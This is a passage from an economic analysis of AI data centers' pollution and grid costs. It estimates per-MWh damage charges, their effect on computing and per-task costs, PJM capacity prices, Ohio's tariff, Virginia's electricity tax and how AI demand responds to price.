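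Better Data Center Project also estimates that Anthropic alone could emit 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2028, which would do about $6 billion of damage at $190 a ton. Muller put the damage from all AI use in US data centers in 2025 at only $3.7 billion, assuming AI used 15 percent of their electricity. That share looks too low. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), data centers use 5 percent of US electricity and those focused on AI probably use about 2 percent, which is 40 percent of the data center total. Using that share, and removing the cryptocurrency mines in Muller's data, would raise the 2025 damage to about $8 billion.

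Both figures are small compared with what AI might add to the economy. Muller calculates that if AI raised US gross domestic product by 0.5 percent, the $3.7 billion would equal 2.4 percent of the gain. This is a reason not to ban AI on environmental grounds, but it is weak evidence about whether to charge for the damage, because total benefits can far exceed total damage even when many individual uses are worth less than the harm they do.

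Han and colleagues did use marginal rates in one exercise, which shows how much damage a company could avoid without cutting its computing. They simulated moving computing among a technology company's 13 US data center locations every five minutes, with each site able to use up to 1.5 times its normal energy. When the scheduling took into account electricity prices, health costs and a carbon price of $50 a ton, health costs fell by 25 percent, carbon emissions by 2 percent and the power bill by 3 percent. When it minimized carbon alone, emissions fell by 7 percent but health costs rose by 3 percent, because places with low-carbon power are often not those where pollution does the least harm.

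The simulation assumes that work can move freely between sites as long as they have capacity. This is easier for training than for a chatbot that must answer in a second or two. Still, operators facing a charge would look for savings like these before passing the cost on to customers.

### Emissions that already carry a price

Some power plants already pay for part of their pollution. The European Union's emissions trading system requires plants to surrender a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and plants include the cost of permits in their electricity prices. California and several northeastern states run similar programs. Texas, Ohio, Iowa and Georgia, which are among the states with the most pollution damage from data centers, have no statewide carbon price.

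Muller's damage estimates do not subtract what power plants pay for permits, so adding the full $101 on top of a permit price would charge twice for the same ton. If a permit cost $80, electricity releasing 0.42 tons per MWh would already include $34 in carbon costs, leaving $67 to charge. Carbon prices commonly range from $10 to $200 a ton, according to Han and colleagues, so permit prices would cover very little of the damage in some places and exceed the carbon portion in others.

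Under a firm cap on carbon emissions, a data center's extra power use does not raise the total. When a data center in Germany uses more power, the plants supplying it need more permits, so some other plant or factory must emit less. A special carbon charge on data centers would then mainly free up permits for others to use. The EU cap is not quite this rigid, because the system cancels some surplus permits, but the case for an additional carbon charge on AI is still much weaker in Germany than in Texas. Carbon permits do not cover the harm from soot and other local pollutants in either place.

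### From damage to the cost of computing

The effect of a charge on AI use also depends on how large the charge is relative to the price of compute. Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1 GW data center, owned by a large US technology company and filled with Nvidia servers, costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. This includes power, staff, maintenance and taxes, plus the cost of servers and buildings spread over their useful lives. The estimate assumes a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.14, equipment running at 71 percent of its rated power and electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

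Neither Muller nor Epoch AI calculated what a pollution charge would do to this total, but the arithmetic is simple. One megawatt of computing equipment uses

8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 ≈ 7,090 MWh a year.

At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $591,000, or 7 percent of the total cost of running the data center. A charge of $101 per MWh would add about $716,000, more than doubling the power bill and raising the total cost by 8.4 percent.

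The data center spends about $1.20 for every kilowatt-hour it draws. Electricity accounts for 8 cents of that, and most of the rest pays for equipment and buildings. The charge would add 10 cents. The table applies the same method to other estimates of the damage.

| Basis for the charge | Charge per MWh | Added cost per MW per year | Rise in data center cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muller, local air pollution only | $18 | $128,000 | 1.5% |
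| Muller, carbon at $50 a ton | $40 | $284,000 | 3.3% |
| IMF, carbon and air pollution | $52 | $369,000 | 4.3% |
| Muller, less an $80 carbon permit | $67 | $475,000 | 5.6% |
| Muller, main estimate | $101 | $716,000 | 8.4% |
| Muller, deadlier fine particles | $126 | $893,000 | 10.5% |
| Muller, Iowa | $152 | $1,078,000 | 12.7% |
| Coal as the responding fuel, carbon only | $190 | $1,347,000 | 15.8% |

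The cost model is also uncertain. Servers are the largest expense, and the yearly cost depends on how long they last. If the computing equipment lasted three years, Epoch AI's yearly total for the 1 GW facility would be about $13 billion, and the charge would add 5.5 percent. If it lasted seven years, the total would be about $7 billion, and the charge would add 10.2 percent. Epoch AI also assumes that all the power comes from the grid, and a data center with its own gas turbines would probably cost more.

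A separate estimate of construction costs supports the model. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion to build, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for real estate and power infrastructure. Epoch AI's method counts each dollar of equipment as 24 cents of annual cost and each dollar of buildings as 13 cents. On that basis, the campus would cost about $8.3 billion a year, or $8.9 billion with electricity, before staff and maintenance. The charge would then be 8 percent of the total.

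An AI company's prices would usually rise by a smaller percentage than its computing costs, because the price of a token also has to cover engineers, sales staff and any profit. If computing made up 60 percent of the price, passing on the full 8.4 percent increase would raise the price by about 5 percent. The computing cost of the company's own training runs would still rise by the full 8.4 percent.

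### A chatbot message and an agent's task

Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours (Wh), including a share of the energy that went into developing the model. At $101 per MWh, the charge would be about $0.00006 per message, so someone who sent ten messages a day would owe 22 cents a year. Ten seconds spent typing a question, valued at $20 an hour, is worth more than 900 times the charge for one message.

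According to Our World in Data, Google estimated in 2025 that its median Gemini text query uses 0.24 Wh, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. These figures match the ends of the range used earlier.

AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, use far more energy. *TokWatt* (2026), an open database of AI energy estimates, gives 150 Wh for one task delegated to an agent and 321 Wh for a session with a coding agent. The table converts *TokWatt*'s figures into charges. The last column shows the data center's total cost at $1.20 per kilowatt-hour, which assumes these uses run in the kind of facility Epoch AI modeled.

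| Use | Energy | Range of estimates | Charge at $101 per MWh | Data center cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 0.003¢ | 0.04¢ |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh | 0.012¢ | 0.14¢ |
| Task delegated to an agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 1.5¢ | 18¢ |
| Coding-agent session | 321 Wh | 41–1,200 Wh | 3.2¢ | 38¢ |
| Developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 Wh | 22¢ | $2.58 |

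A developer who used agents on 250 days a year would be charged about $54, or $30 to $149 across the range. An employer paying a developer's salary is unlikely to cancel the tool over that. The charge might matter more for automated agent tasks that are close to break-even, where 1.5 cents could decide whether a task is worth running.

The figures for agents are much less reliable than those for chat. The 150 Wh figure comes from a single estimate, and the highest figure for a coding session is 29 times the lowest. Our World in Data cites the International Energy Agency's 2026 estimates of 1.1 Wh for a standard agent request and about 50 Wh for one with reasoning. These estimates count only the electricity used by the chips. At 50 Wh, the charge would be half a cent.

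Agents' energy use is hard to estimate partly because they read the same text repeatedly. At each step, the model needs the whole history of the task, so the provider caches its earlier calculations to avoid repeating them. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that these cached reads make up 94.8 percent of the tokens coding agents process. The amount of text the model handles grows 5.3-fold over a session, but only 1.4-fold during a single task. An estimate that gave every token the same energy would therefore be badly wrong. A token tax that treated cached tokens like any others would have a similar flaw, since most of the tax would fall on the tokens that take the least computing.

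### How long falling prices would hide the charge

If AI prices keep falling at their recent rate, the decline will soon offset an 8.4 percent rise. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004.

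At that pace, the time needed to make up the charge is

365 × ln(1.084) / ln(13) ≈ 12 days.

How long falling costs would take to offset the charge depends on which estimate of the decline is right. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, and that the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. At that slower rate, the charge would be offset in 19 days. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the cost of fixed performance falls 5 to 10 times a year, which gives 13 to 18 days. Improvements in hardware alone would take about 74 days, based on the 49 percent annual growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023 reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

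Benchmarks also leave out part of what people pay. Many users move to the newest model instead of buying last year's performance for less, and *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models has risen. Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), measures the 13-fold decline since 2023, a period of heavy investment when some AI companies may have sold below cost. Prices might fall more slowly if they had to cover all costs.

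Even a short delay would have an effect. Two years after the charge began, AI would be much cheaper than today but would still cost 8.4 percent more to run than without the charge. Some tasks that would otherwise have become worth doing would remain slightly too expensive. The much larger fall in prices would hide this effect in sales figures.

The charge may also grow relative to other costs. When a task gets cheaper because the model needs less computing, its electricity use and pollution charge fall too, so the percentage the charge adds stays about the same. When the equipment gets cheaper, that percentage rises. Epoch AI's previous cost model, for a smaller data center with older servers, came to $10.8 million per megawatt a year, compared with $8.5 million in the current one. The same $716,000 charge would have added 6.6 percent to the earlier figure.

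## Grid costs and the charges already placed on data centers

A charge of $101 per megawatt-hour (MWh) would cover the pollution from a data center's electricity, but not the data center's effect on other customers' bills. That effect is harder to price, partly because a new data center can either raise or lower those bills.

### How one customer changes everyone's bill

Much of the cost of a power network stays the same however much electricity flows through it. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on lines, substations and staff, and recovers the money evenly from 10 million MWh of sales. Each megawatt-hour then carries $100 of network cost. A data center that buys another 1 million MWh and needs no new equipment lowers that to about $91. If serving it costs the utility an extra $200 million a year, everyone pays about $109. If the utility builds the equipment and the data center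 never opens, the remaining customers pay $120.

In practice, utilities don't spread costs evenly, because regulators decide how much each class of customer pays. Aton (2026) reported in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* that Virginia's regulators had ordered Dominion Energy to charge data centers more for transmission, which should take hundreds of millions of dollars off other customers' bills.

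In some regions, data centers also affect the price of keeping power plants available. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds an auction, called a capacity market, in which it pays plants to be available in a future year. Every plant that wins gets the same price. Suppose PJM buys 100,000 megawatts (MW) at $100 per megawatt per day, or $10 million a day, and data centers then add 5,000 MW of demand and push the price to $150. The data centers pay $750,000 a day for their share, and everyone else now pays $15 million a day for the same 100,000 MW.

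PJM buys enough capacity to meet the demand it forecasts, so planned data centers can raise the price as well as existing ones. Customers pay that price in the year PJM bought the capacity for, even if the planned data centers haven't opened by then.

### Rising prices in PJM

PJM's auctions have become much more expensive as its forecasts have come to include data centers. According to RTO Insider, PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of one auction's $14.7 billion cost to data centers. Forecast data center load alone had more than doubled the auction's revenue. The monitor thought supply would eventually have tightened anyway, but slowly enough for the market to react.

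The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the auction for 2028/2029 to data centers. Over the last four auctions, their share was $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of the total.

Customers are already paying for the earlier auctions. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per MWh in the first half of 2026, and Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity prices. The difference of $11.11 was more than half of that period's capacity cost. Utility Dive (2026) puts the difference at $10.48 for January through July and notes that this excludes any effect on energy or transmission prices.

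Data centers did not cause the whole price increase, though. Wholesale power cost $38 more per MWh than in the first half of 2025, with energy accounting for $23 of the increase and capacity for $13. The energy price was unusually high in January, at $155, compared with $40 to $48 each month from March to June.

A price cap reduces the monitor's estimates of how much data centers add to auction costs, because it holds down the actual price but would matter less in a market without data centers. According to Utility Dive, one recent auction would have cost $9.9 billion more without the cap. The cap may be why data centers' share of the auction cost fell from 63 percent to 38 percent even though the data center load in PJM's peak forecast rose from 7,927 MW to 21,470 MW. The cap also doesn't add generating capacity. Utility Dive reported that PJM fell about 210 MW short of its reserve target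 in the 2026/2027 auction and about 6,520 MW short in the next one.

### Falling prices in the state averages

Nationally, however, growth in electricity demand tended to lower retail prices in the years to 2024. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared price changes in the 48 contiguous states. It used a regression to separate the effect of growing demand from that of rooftop solar, renewable energy mandates, gas prices and other factors. Between 2019 and 2024, a state whose electricity sales grew by 10 percent more than another's saw its average price fall by about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour ($6 per MWh) relative to the other's, after inflation.

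Their explanation matches the $91 case in the example above. Utilities had been spending heavily on power lines, often to replace old equipment, and states with growing sales could spread that cost over more electricity. The result had the same sign in all five five-year periods they tested, but it was statistically significant in only three.

The result is weaker evidence about household bills. When Wiser and colleagues looked only at residential prices, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The average may also have fallen partly because data centers pay less per kilowatt-hour than other customers. Suppose a state sells 100 million MWh at an average of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, and data centers then buy another 10 million MWh at 8 cents, roughly the price in Epoch AI's cost model. The average falls to about 12.5 cents without anybody's bill changing, and that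 drop is about three-quarters of the 0.6 cents.

Cheap power may also attract growth in demand. Wiser and colleagues treat demand growth as a cause of price changes, not a result, reasoning that customers change their consumption little within five years of a price change. This is a good argument for households and existing factories but less convincing for data center developers, who can choose a state partly for its prices.

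Still, the two records conflict less than they seem to. The Berkeley study ends in 2024, before the first of the expensive PJM auctions reached customers' bills in June 2025, and Wiser and colleagues cite those auctions as proof that a surge in demand can raise prices quickly. A new customer helps pay for a grid that has spare capacity, but in PJM forecast demand grew faster than anyone could build plants, and the shortage raised the auction price for all capacity, old and new.

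The market's design matters mainly when there is a shortage. Wiser and colleagues found no consistent relationship, at least through 2024, between a state's price changes and its membership in an organized wholesale market. A state whose utilities own their plants could also run short, but its regulators would normally add the cost of new plants to everyone's rates without raising what customers pay for the old ones.

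### Adding a grid cost to the pollution charge

The monitor's $11.11 is spread over every megawatt-hour that PJM delivered, most of which went to homes and other businesses, so it can't simply be added to the $101 pollution charge. Multiplied by the 405 million MWh delivered in the first half of 2026, it comes to $4.5 billion. If data centers drew the full 7,927 MW that PJM had forecast, day and night, they used about 34 million MWh in those six months. Recovering the whole $4.5 billion from them would take a charge of about $131 per MWh, more than the pollution charge.

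Most of that $131 does not belong in a Pigouvian tax. When a data center's demand raises the price of an existing power plant, other customers lose roughly what the plant's owner gains. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and normally exclude it from a corrective charge because it transfers money without using up resources. Pollution, by contrast, does damage without giving anyone a matching gain. A regulator might still want to protect households from the transfer on grounds of fairness.

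Any cost of serving data centers that their own bills leave out does belong. One such cost may be the scarcity hidden by PJM's price cap. The $9.9 billion comes to about $12 per MWh when spread over the roughly 820 million MWh that PJM delivered in the year to June 2026. This rough figure depends on the demand curve that PJM draws up for the auction, and it probably overstates the cost of serving a steady user such as a data center, which needs less peak capacity per MWh than a household with air conditioning.

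| Charge on data center electricity | Per MWh | Rise in data center cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution only | $101 | 8.4% |
| Pollution plus scarcity hidden by the price cap | $113 | 9.4% |
| Pollution plus the whole rise in PJM's capacity bill | $232 | 19.4% |

This evidence supports at most the middle row, and only for PJM. In a region with spare capacity, the right grid charge could be zero. The last row is roughly what a government would charge to refund every customer for the higher capacity prices.

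Monitoring Analytics prefers changing the market to taxing electricity. It wants PJM to buy capacity for data centers in a separate auction, so that they pay for their own plants without raising the price for everyone else. That would address the transfer directly, and would also make computing in PJM more expensive, by an amount that depends on the cost of new power plants.

### Ohio's charge for reserved capacity

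Ohio has started charging for a different cost, the risk that a utility builds for data centers that never come. AEP Ohio had stopped signing new data centers in central Ohio because it had run out of transmission capacity there. In July 2025 the state's utility commission ordered it to write a separate tariff, or set of prices and terms, for these customers. According to PUCO (2025), the commission adopted a settlement backed by the utility, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart over a rival one backed by Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a manufacturers' group.

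AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centers of 25 MW or more. Developers sign contracts of up to 12 years, with up to four years to reach full power and eight more after that. Data centers with contracts above roughly 117 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. One with a 200 MW contract pays for at least 170 MW. The minimum is lower for smaller sites, so a data center with a 50 MW contract must pay for about 36 MW, or 73 percent.

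A customer can end the contract only after five years at full power, and then owes three more years of minimum charges. Unless it has strong credit and plenty of cash, it must also put up collateral worth half of the minimum charges for the whole term. If it cancels before the connection is finished, it must reimburse AEP Ohio for what the utility spent building it.

These terms deal well with the $120 case in the example, in which other customers pay for lines that nobody uses. They don't cover pollution or capacity prices, since AEP Ohio owns the wires and not the power plants. They also give a data center no reason to do less computing once it has signed. A site with a 200 MW contract that draws only 100 MW pays for 170 MW, so it can add 70 MW of computing without paying more for its connection. It would pay for the extra energy, but at a price the tariff doesn't change. This kind of charge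 can affect which data centers get built, but it has almost no influence on which AI uses they run.

AEP Ohio's queue of projects shrank quickly. Fifty customers had asked for 30,000 MW, about three times New York City's peak demand (Tomich, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, 2026). Developers then had to pay up to $100,000 for a formal study, and 36 sites totaling 13,023 MW did so. By February 2026, developers had signed contracts for only 5,642 MW (New Project Media, *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*, 2026). Contracts for another 12,219 MW were signed before the tariff took effect and keep their old terms for now. More than two-thirds of the data center capacity under contract with AEP Ohio is therefore exempt from the tariff.

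AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, as intended. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disagrees. Its president said in The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) that the utility made the 30,000 MW claim for the media and never used the figure for planning, and that AEP had not cut the forecast it gives PJM.

An AEP presentation to PJM supports part of this complaint. AEP (2025) started from a queue of 38,000 MW, counted only the 13,000 MW that had requested studies, and took 85 percent of that to reflect the tariff's minimum payment, which gave a forecast of 11,100 MW. Most of the projects that disappeared had therefore already dropped out of the forecast by September 2025. The later fall to 5,642 MW matters more for other customers. AEP Ohio told regulators that PJM's transmission planning would now use the smaller load. If PJM's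 capacity forecasts also use it, the tariff could hold down prices in future auctions.

Developers had other reasons to drop out. The tariff gave them 60 days to sign, and by then AEP Ohio had told them how long they would have to wait for power. AEP Ohio (2025) said it could not reliably serve any of the 13,023 MW until a new high-voltage line was ready, in about late 2031. Some sites in central Ohio would have to wait until about 2033.

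Waiting cannot fully explain why so many projects did not sign. Developers outside central Ohio had the earlier date but signed for only 800 of their 3,215 MW, about a quarter. In central Ohio, developers signed for about half, even though many of their sites faced the longer wait. Developers outside central Ohio may have had weaker projects, or more attractive sites in other states.

Some data centers may have decided to generate their own power. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a critique of the tariff by the Buckeye Institute, a think tank, estimates that connecting to AEP's grid takes four to five years, while an on-site gas turbine can be running in 12 to 18 months. A company in a hurry might accept more expensive power to save that time. A data center that leaves the grid pays nothing toward shared lines and may pollute more than it would have on grid power. AEP Ohio's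 count of signed contracts doesn't show whether a project that didn't sign was canceled, moved to Indiana, or bought turbines.

The tariff may still change because the manufacturers have appealed. In March 2026 the state's consumer advocate filed a brief at the Ohio Supreme Court defending the tariff, as Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026) reported. In August the commission added a requirement that data centers notify AEP Ohio when they plan to increase their power use, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026).

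### Virginia's tax on electricity

Virginia taxes the electricity itself, which is closer to the charge economists have in mind. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), data center operators pay 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use, or $11 per MWh. Utilities add the tax to operators' bills, and operators that generate their own power pay the state directly. The tax took effect on July 1, 2026, the day after Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it into law, and runs until the end of June 2028.

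Muller estimates $92 of pollution damage per MWh in Virginia, so the tax covers about 12 percent of the damage. In the kind of data center that Epoch AI modeled, the tax would add about $78,000 a year per megawatt of computing equipment, or 0.9 percent of the total cost.

*Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*, a summary by the accounting firm BDO, describes the tax as a compromise. Some lawmakers wanted to end a sales tax exemption on data center equipment, which saved the companies $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025. The state instead kept the exemption and introduced a tax meant to raise $600 million a year, less than a third of that saving.

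The law also limits the revenue. Anything the tax raises above $600 million in a fiscal year, minus the cost of running it, goes back to the operators in proportion to what they paid. The limit binds when data centers use

$600 million / $11 per MWh ≈ 54.5 million MWh,

or 54.5 terawatt-hours (TWh), in a year. That is equivalent to a constant draw of about 6,200 MW. Beyond that point the total tax on the industry stops rising, as the table shows. It leaves out administrative costs and values pollution at $92 per MWh.

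| Data center use in a year | Tax billed | Refund | Net tax | Net tax per MWh | Pollution damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 TWh | $440 million | None | $440 million | $11.00 | $3.7 billion |
| 54.5 TWh | $600 million | None | $600 million | $11.00 | $5.0 billion |
| 70 TWh | $770 million | $170 million | $600 million | $8.57 | $6.4 billion |
| 100 TWh | $1.1 billion | $500 million | $600 million | $6.00 | $9.2 billion |

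The state expects to collect $600 million a year, so it expects data centers to be near the limit already. If they grow from there, the industry as a whole pays nothing extra for the additional pollution.

Individual companies still pay more tax when they use more electricity. Suppose data centers in the state use 70 TWh a year and one operator uses 14 TWh of that, so it owes $120 million of the $600 million net tax. If it alone adds 1 TWh, its bill rises by about $6.8 million and its competitors' combined bills fall by the same amount. The operator therefore pays about $7 for each additional MWh, compared with $11 below the limit. But this incentive to limit use weakens as the industry grows, even though the damage from each MWh stays the same.

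Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, worried that the revenue, which helps pay for cheaper health insurance for 200,000 Virginians, could give the state a stake in building more data centers. The limit partly addresses this political objection. The state would have that stake below 54.5 TWh, but new data centers add nothing to this revenue above that level, although lawmakers could be tempted to raise the limit.

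The tax rate is the same for clean and dirty power, so an operator pays $11 per MWh whether it builds a solar farm or installs diesel generators. The tax does avoid one weakness of the Ohio tariff, because a data center can't escape it by generating its own power.

It is too early to tell whether companies have responded to the tax. *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (Kutner, 2026) reported that the first collection, in October, raised $25 million, and that officials said they were optimistic about reaching $600 million a year. At that pace, the two months that the collection should have covered by law would have brought in $100 million. *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (Scott, 2026) also described the revenue as slow to arrive.

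Delays in billing or payment are a much more likely cause of the $75 million shortfall than a drop in data centers' power use. Data centers would have had to cut their use by three-quarters within two months, and a tax that adds less than 1 percent to their costs could not plausibly lead to that. Even a year of data will be hard to interpret, because Virginia's regulators are raising data centers' transmission charges at about the same time.

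The tax might have more effect on where companies build. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that the tax could influence decisions about expansion and advises operators to check whether their contracts pass it on to customers. A move out of state could make the pollution worse. If a state tax at the full $92 pushed a project from Virginia to Iowa, the same electricity would do $152 of damage per MWh.

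### What other taxes would price

A federal tax would remove the incentive to move between states, but not the incentive to move abroad. In Congress, Senator Ron Wyden has proposed an excise tax, and a 2026 bill would tax AI tokens. One plan that Roll Call described, an excise on data centers' energy use, would work like a national version of Virginia's tax. Without Virginia's rule on self-generated power, it would give companies another reason to install gas turbines.

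Two hypothetical AI services show how much a company's tax bill depends on what the government taxes. Each uses 2,000 MWh a year. The first runs a small model day and night on wind power and sells 10 trillion output tokens for $5 million. The second runs a large model on coal power, mostly at busy times, so it reserves three times as much grid capacity. It sells 0.25 trillion output tokens for $10 million. The table sets each tax at the rate that would raise $404,000 from the two services together, which is what a charge of $101 per MWh would raise.

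| What the government taxes | Small model on wind power | Large model on coal power |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $202,000 | $202,000 |
| Emissions | $0 | $404,000 |
| Reserved grid capacity | $101,000 | $303,000 |
| Revenue | $135,000 | $269,000 |
| Output tokens | $394,000 | $10,000 |

The example is deliberately lopsided, but it shows that a token tax can fall almost entirely on the clean service rather than the polluting one. An emissions tax would fall mostly on the polluting service, but it would not cover the cost of lines and reserve plants. A charge for reserved capacity covers that cost better.

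A revenue tax follows neither cost. It takes more from a company that charges high prices, whether because of expensive computing or a large profit margin, and the company can't reduce it by using cleaner power or more efficient chips. It also doesn't cover training, at least until the new model earns money. For free chatbots it would fall on advertising revenue, if there was any, which doesn't track how much electricity each question used. Its advantage is that companies already record their revenue, though a firm that sells AI as one feature of a larger product would have to decide how much of that revenue to count.

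Of the five, only a token tax would automatically appear in the price developers pay, but Virginia's tax could reach them too if providers added it to their token prices. At $11 per MWh, a coding-agent session that uses 321 watt-hours would cost an extra 0.35 cents.

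## Market data on how AI demand responds to price

A charge of $101 per megawatt-hour would raise the cost of running an AI data center by about 8.4 percent. If AI companies added all of that to their prices, the fall in use would depend on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 percent. Figures for AI from 2025 and 2026 range from 0.55 to 5.5, partly because they measure different kinds of price change.

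### One host, one model and all AI use

When a price rises, customers can buy the same thing from another seller, switch to something similar or buy less. Suppose developers use 100 million tokens a day. Of these, 40 million come from an open model, which its maker lets any company run, and the two companies that run it sell 20 million each. The other 60 million come from other models.

If two hosts each sell 20 million tokens a day of the same model and one raises its price by 10 percent, it might lose 6 million tokens a day, with 4 million going to the other host, 1 million going to a different model, and 1 million disappearing because people drop the task. That host's elasticity is 3. If both hosts raise their prices by 10 percent, customers gain nothing by moving between them, so each host loses only 2 million and the model's elasticity is 1. If every AI company raises its prices by 10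 percent, switching doesn't help, so sales fall by only 1 million in every 20 million as people drop tasks, and the elasticity is 0.5.

An externality charge on all data centers would raise nearly all AI prices together, so the relevant elasticity is the one for all AI use, which should be the smallest. The elasticity for a single host is more relevant to a tax that only some hosts pay. If the United States taxed data centers and Canada did not, developers could send the same requests to a Canadian host, and American hosts would lose far more business than AI as a whole.

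### Comparing hosts of the same model

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the price elasticity of demand for a single host in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used prices and daily token counts from the website of OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one interface. About half of the tokens in recent months went to programming, and the customers are disproportionately startups, so a bank or a hospital might respond differently to prices.

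Demirer and colleagues measured the effect of price by comparing different hosts of the same open model. Comparing different models would understate the effect, because better models cost more but also attract more users. By December 2025, 14 open models had at least ten hosts each, and those hosts often charged quite different prices for the same model. Closed models such as Claude were unsuitable because every company that sells a given closed model charges nearly the same price for it.

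The estimates come from 32,539 daily observations and adjust for each host's speed, response delay and limit on request length. When the only other adjustment was for the date, the elasticity was 0.55, which is too low for the reason above. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. The researchers' preferred estimate, 1.11, also adjusts for lasting differences between hosts and for each model's popularity on each day. Its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. At that estimate, a host that raises its price by 10 percent while its competitors do not would lose about 10 percent of its tokens.

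This is a small response for a product that is nearly the same everywhere, though hosts differ in speed, reliability and how they handle customers' data, and some developers probably don't check prices every day. OpenRouter's software may have exaggerated the response, because it favors cheaper hosts when customers let it choose. If customers leave a host this slowly when they can get the same model elsewhere, they would presumably cut back even less when every price rises at once.

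### Why the Jevons paradox matters for a charge

William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. The Jevons paradox would occur in AI if more efficient models led to more total computing. Suppose a new model does the same work with half the computing, and its price halves. Total computing then rises only if use more than doubles, which requires a price elasticity above 1.

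Demirer and colleagues doubt that this happens in the short run. They estimate an elasticity barely above 1 for one host, and the elasticity for the whole market should be substantially smaller. They leave open whether it happens over several years, because firms take time to decide whether to use AI and what to use it for.

How strongly demand responds to price also determines how much a charge would reduce use. People who expect falling prices to increase total computing should also expect a charge to cut use roughly in proportion to the price rise, or by more. If demand hardly responds to price, efficiency gains will save energy, but a charge won't reduce use much.

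### Grouping models by company and quality

Lisk's thesis at New York University's business school, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), uses weekly OpenRouter data from August 2025 to February 2026 to estimate how demand for groups of models responds to price. The prices of individual models barely changed over that period, so Lisk sorted models by company and tier (flagship, balanced or value) and treated each combination as one product. A product's average price could then change when a new model arrived or customers moved to a cheaper model in the same group.

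The average elasticity was 0.78, but it depends on how much AI use Lisk assumed takes place outside OpenRouter. The main estimate assumes the whole market is twice the size of OpenRouter's. The elasticity is 1.10 if the market is 1.5 times the size, and 1.21 if it is 2.5 times. At three times, the model fails, and customers appear to buy more when the price rises. Lisk calls the level of price sensitivity suggestive.

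The thesis also makes it possible to estimate the effect of raising every price on OpenRouter at once. In this type of model, such a rise can only move customers to the outside option, which means not using OpenRouter. The elasticity is therefore the model's price coefficient multiplied by the share of the market already outside, or 0.211 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11. A 10 percent rise would cut use of OpenRouter by only about 1 percent. The market sizes of 1.5 and 2.5 give elasticities of 0.08 and 0.07.

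These tiny figures are a weak basis for forecasting the effect of a general price rise. Lisk's method filters out anything that affected all products in the same week, which would include such a rise. Demirer and colleagues' method filters it out too. Both studies measure how customers move between sellers, and neither covers a case where customers had nowhere cheaper to go.

### A 19-day sale

In the summer of 2026 some prices fell much further. From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter's customers could buy Terra and Luna, the middle and smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, at half price. On July 30 OpenAI also made lasting cuts to its own list prices, which it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*. Terra became 20 percent cheaper and Luna 80 percent.

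The half-price sale applied on top of the list-price cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) gives Luna's new list price as $1.20 per million output tokens, so the old list price was about $6 and the sale price was 60 cents. For 16 of the 19 days, customers therefore paid 90 percent less than before for Luna and 60 percent less for Terra.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compared use during the sale with the 19 days before it. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and Luna's rose 13.8-fold. Sol, which stayed at full price, rose only 1.11-fold. If the price cuts caused the whole increase, the elasticities were:

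Terra: ln(5.6) / ln(1/0.4) ≈ 1.9

Luna: ln(13.8) / ln(1/0.1) ≈ 1.1

These figures describe individual models, and much of the increase came from customers switching. The two discounted models rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter. Other companies lost 5.3 points of share, about three-quarters of the gain, and other OpenAI models lost 1.9 points. An externality charge would raise the prices of all these models, so it wouldn't cause this kind of switching.

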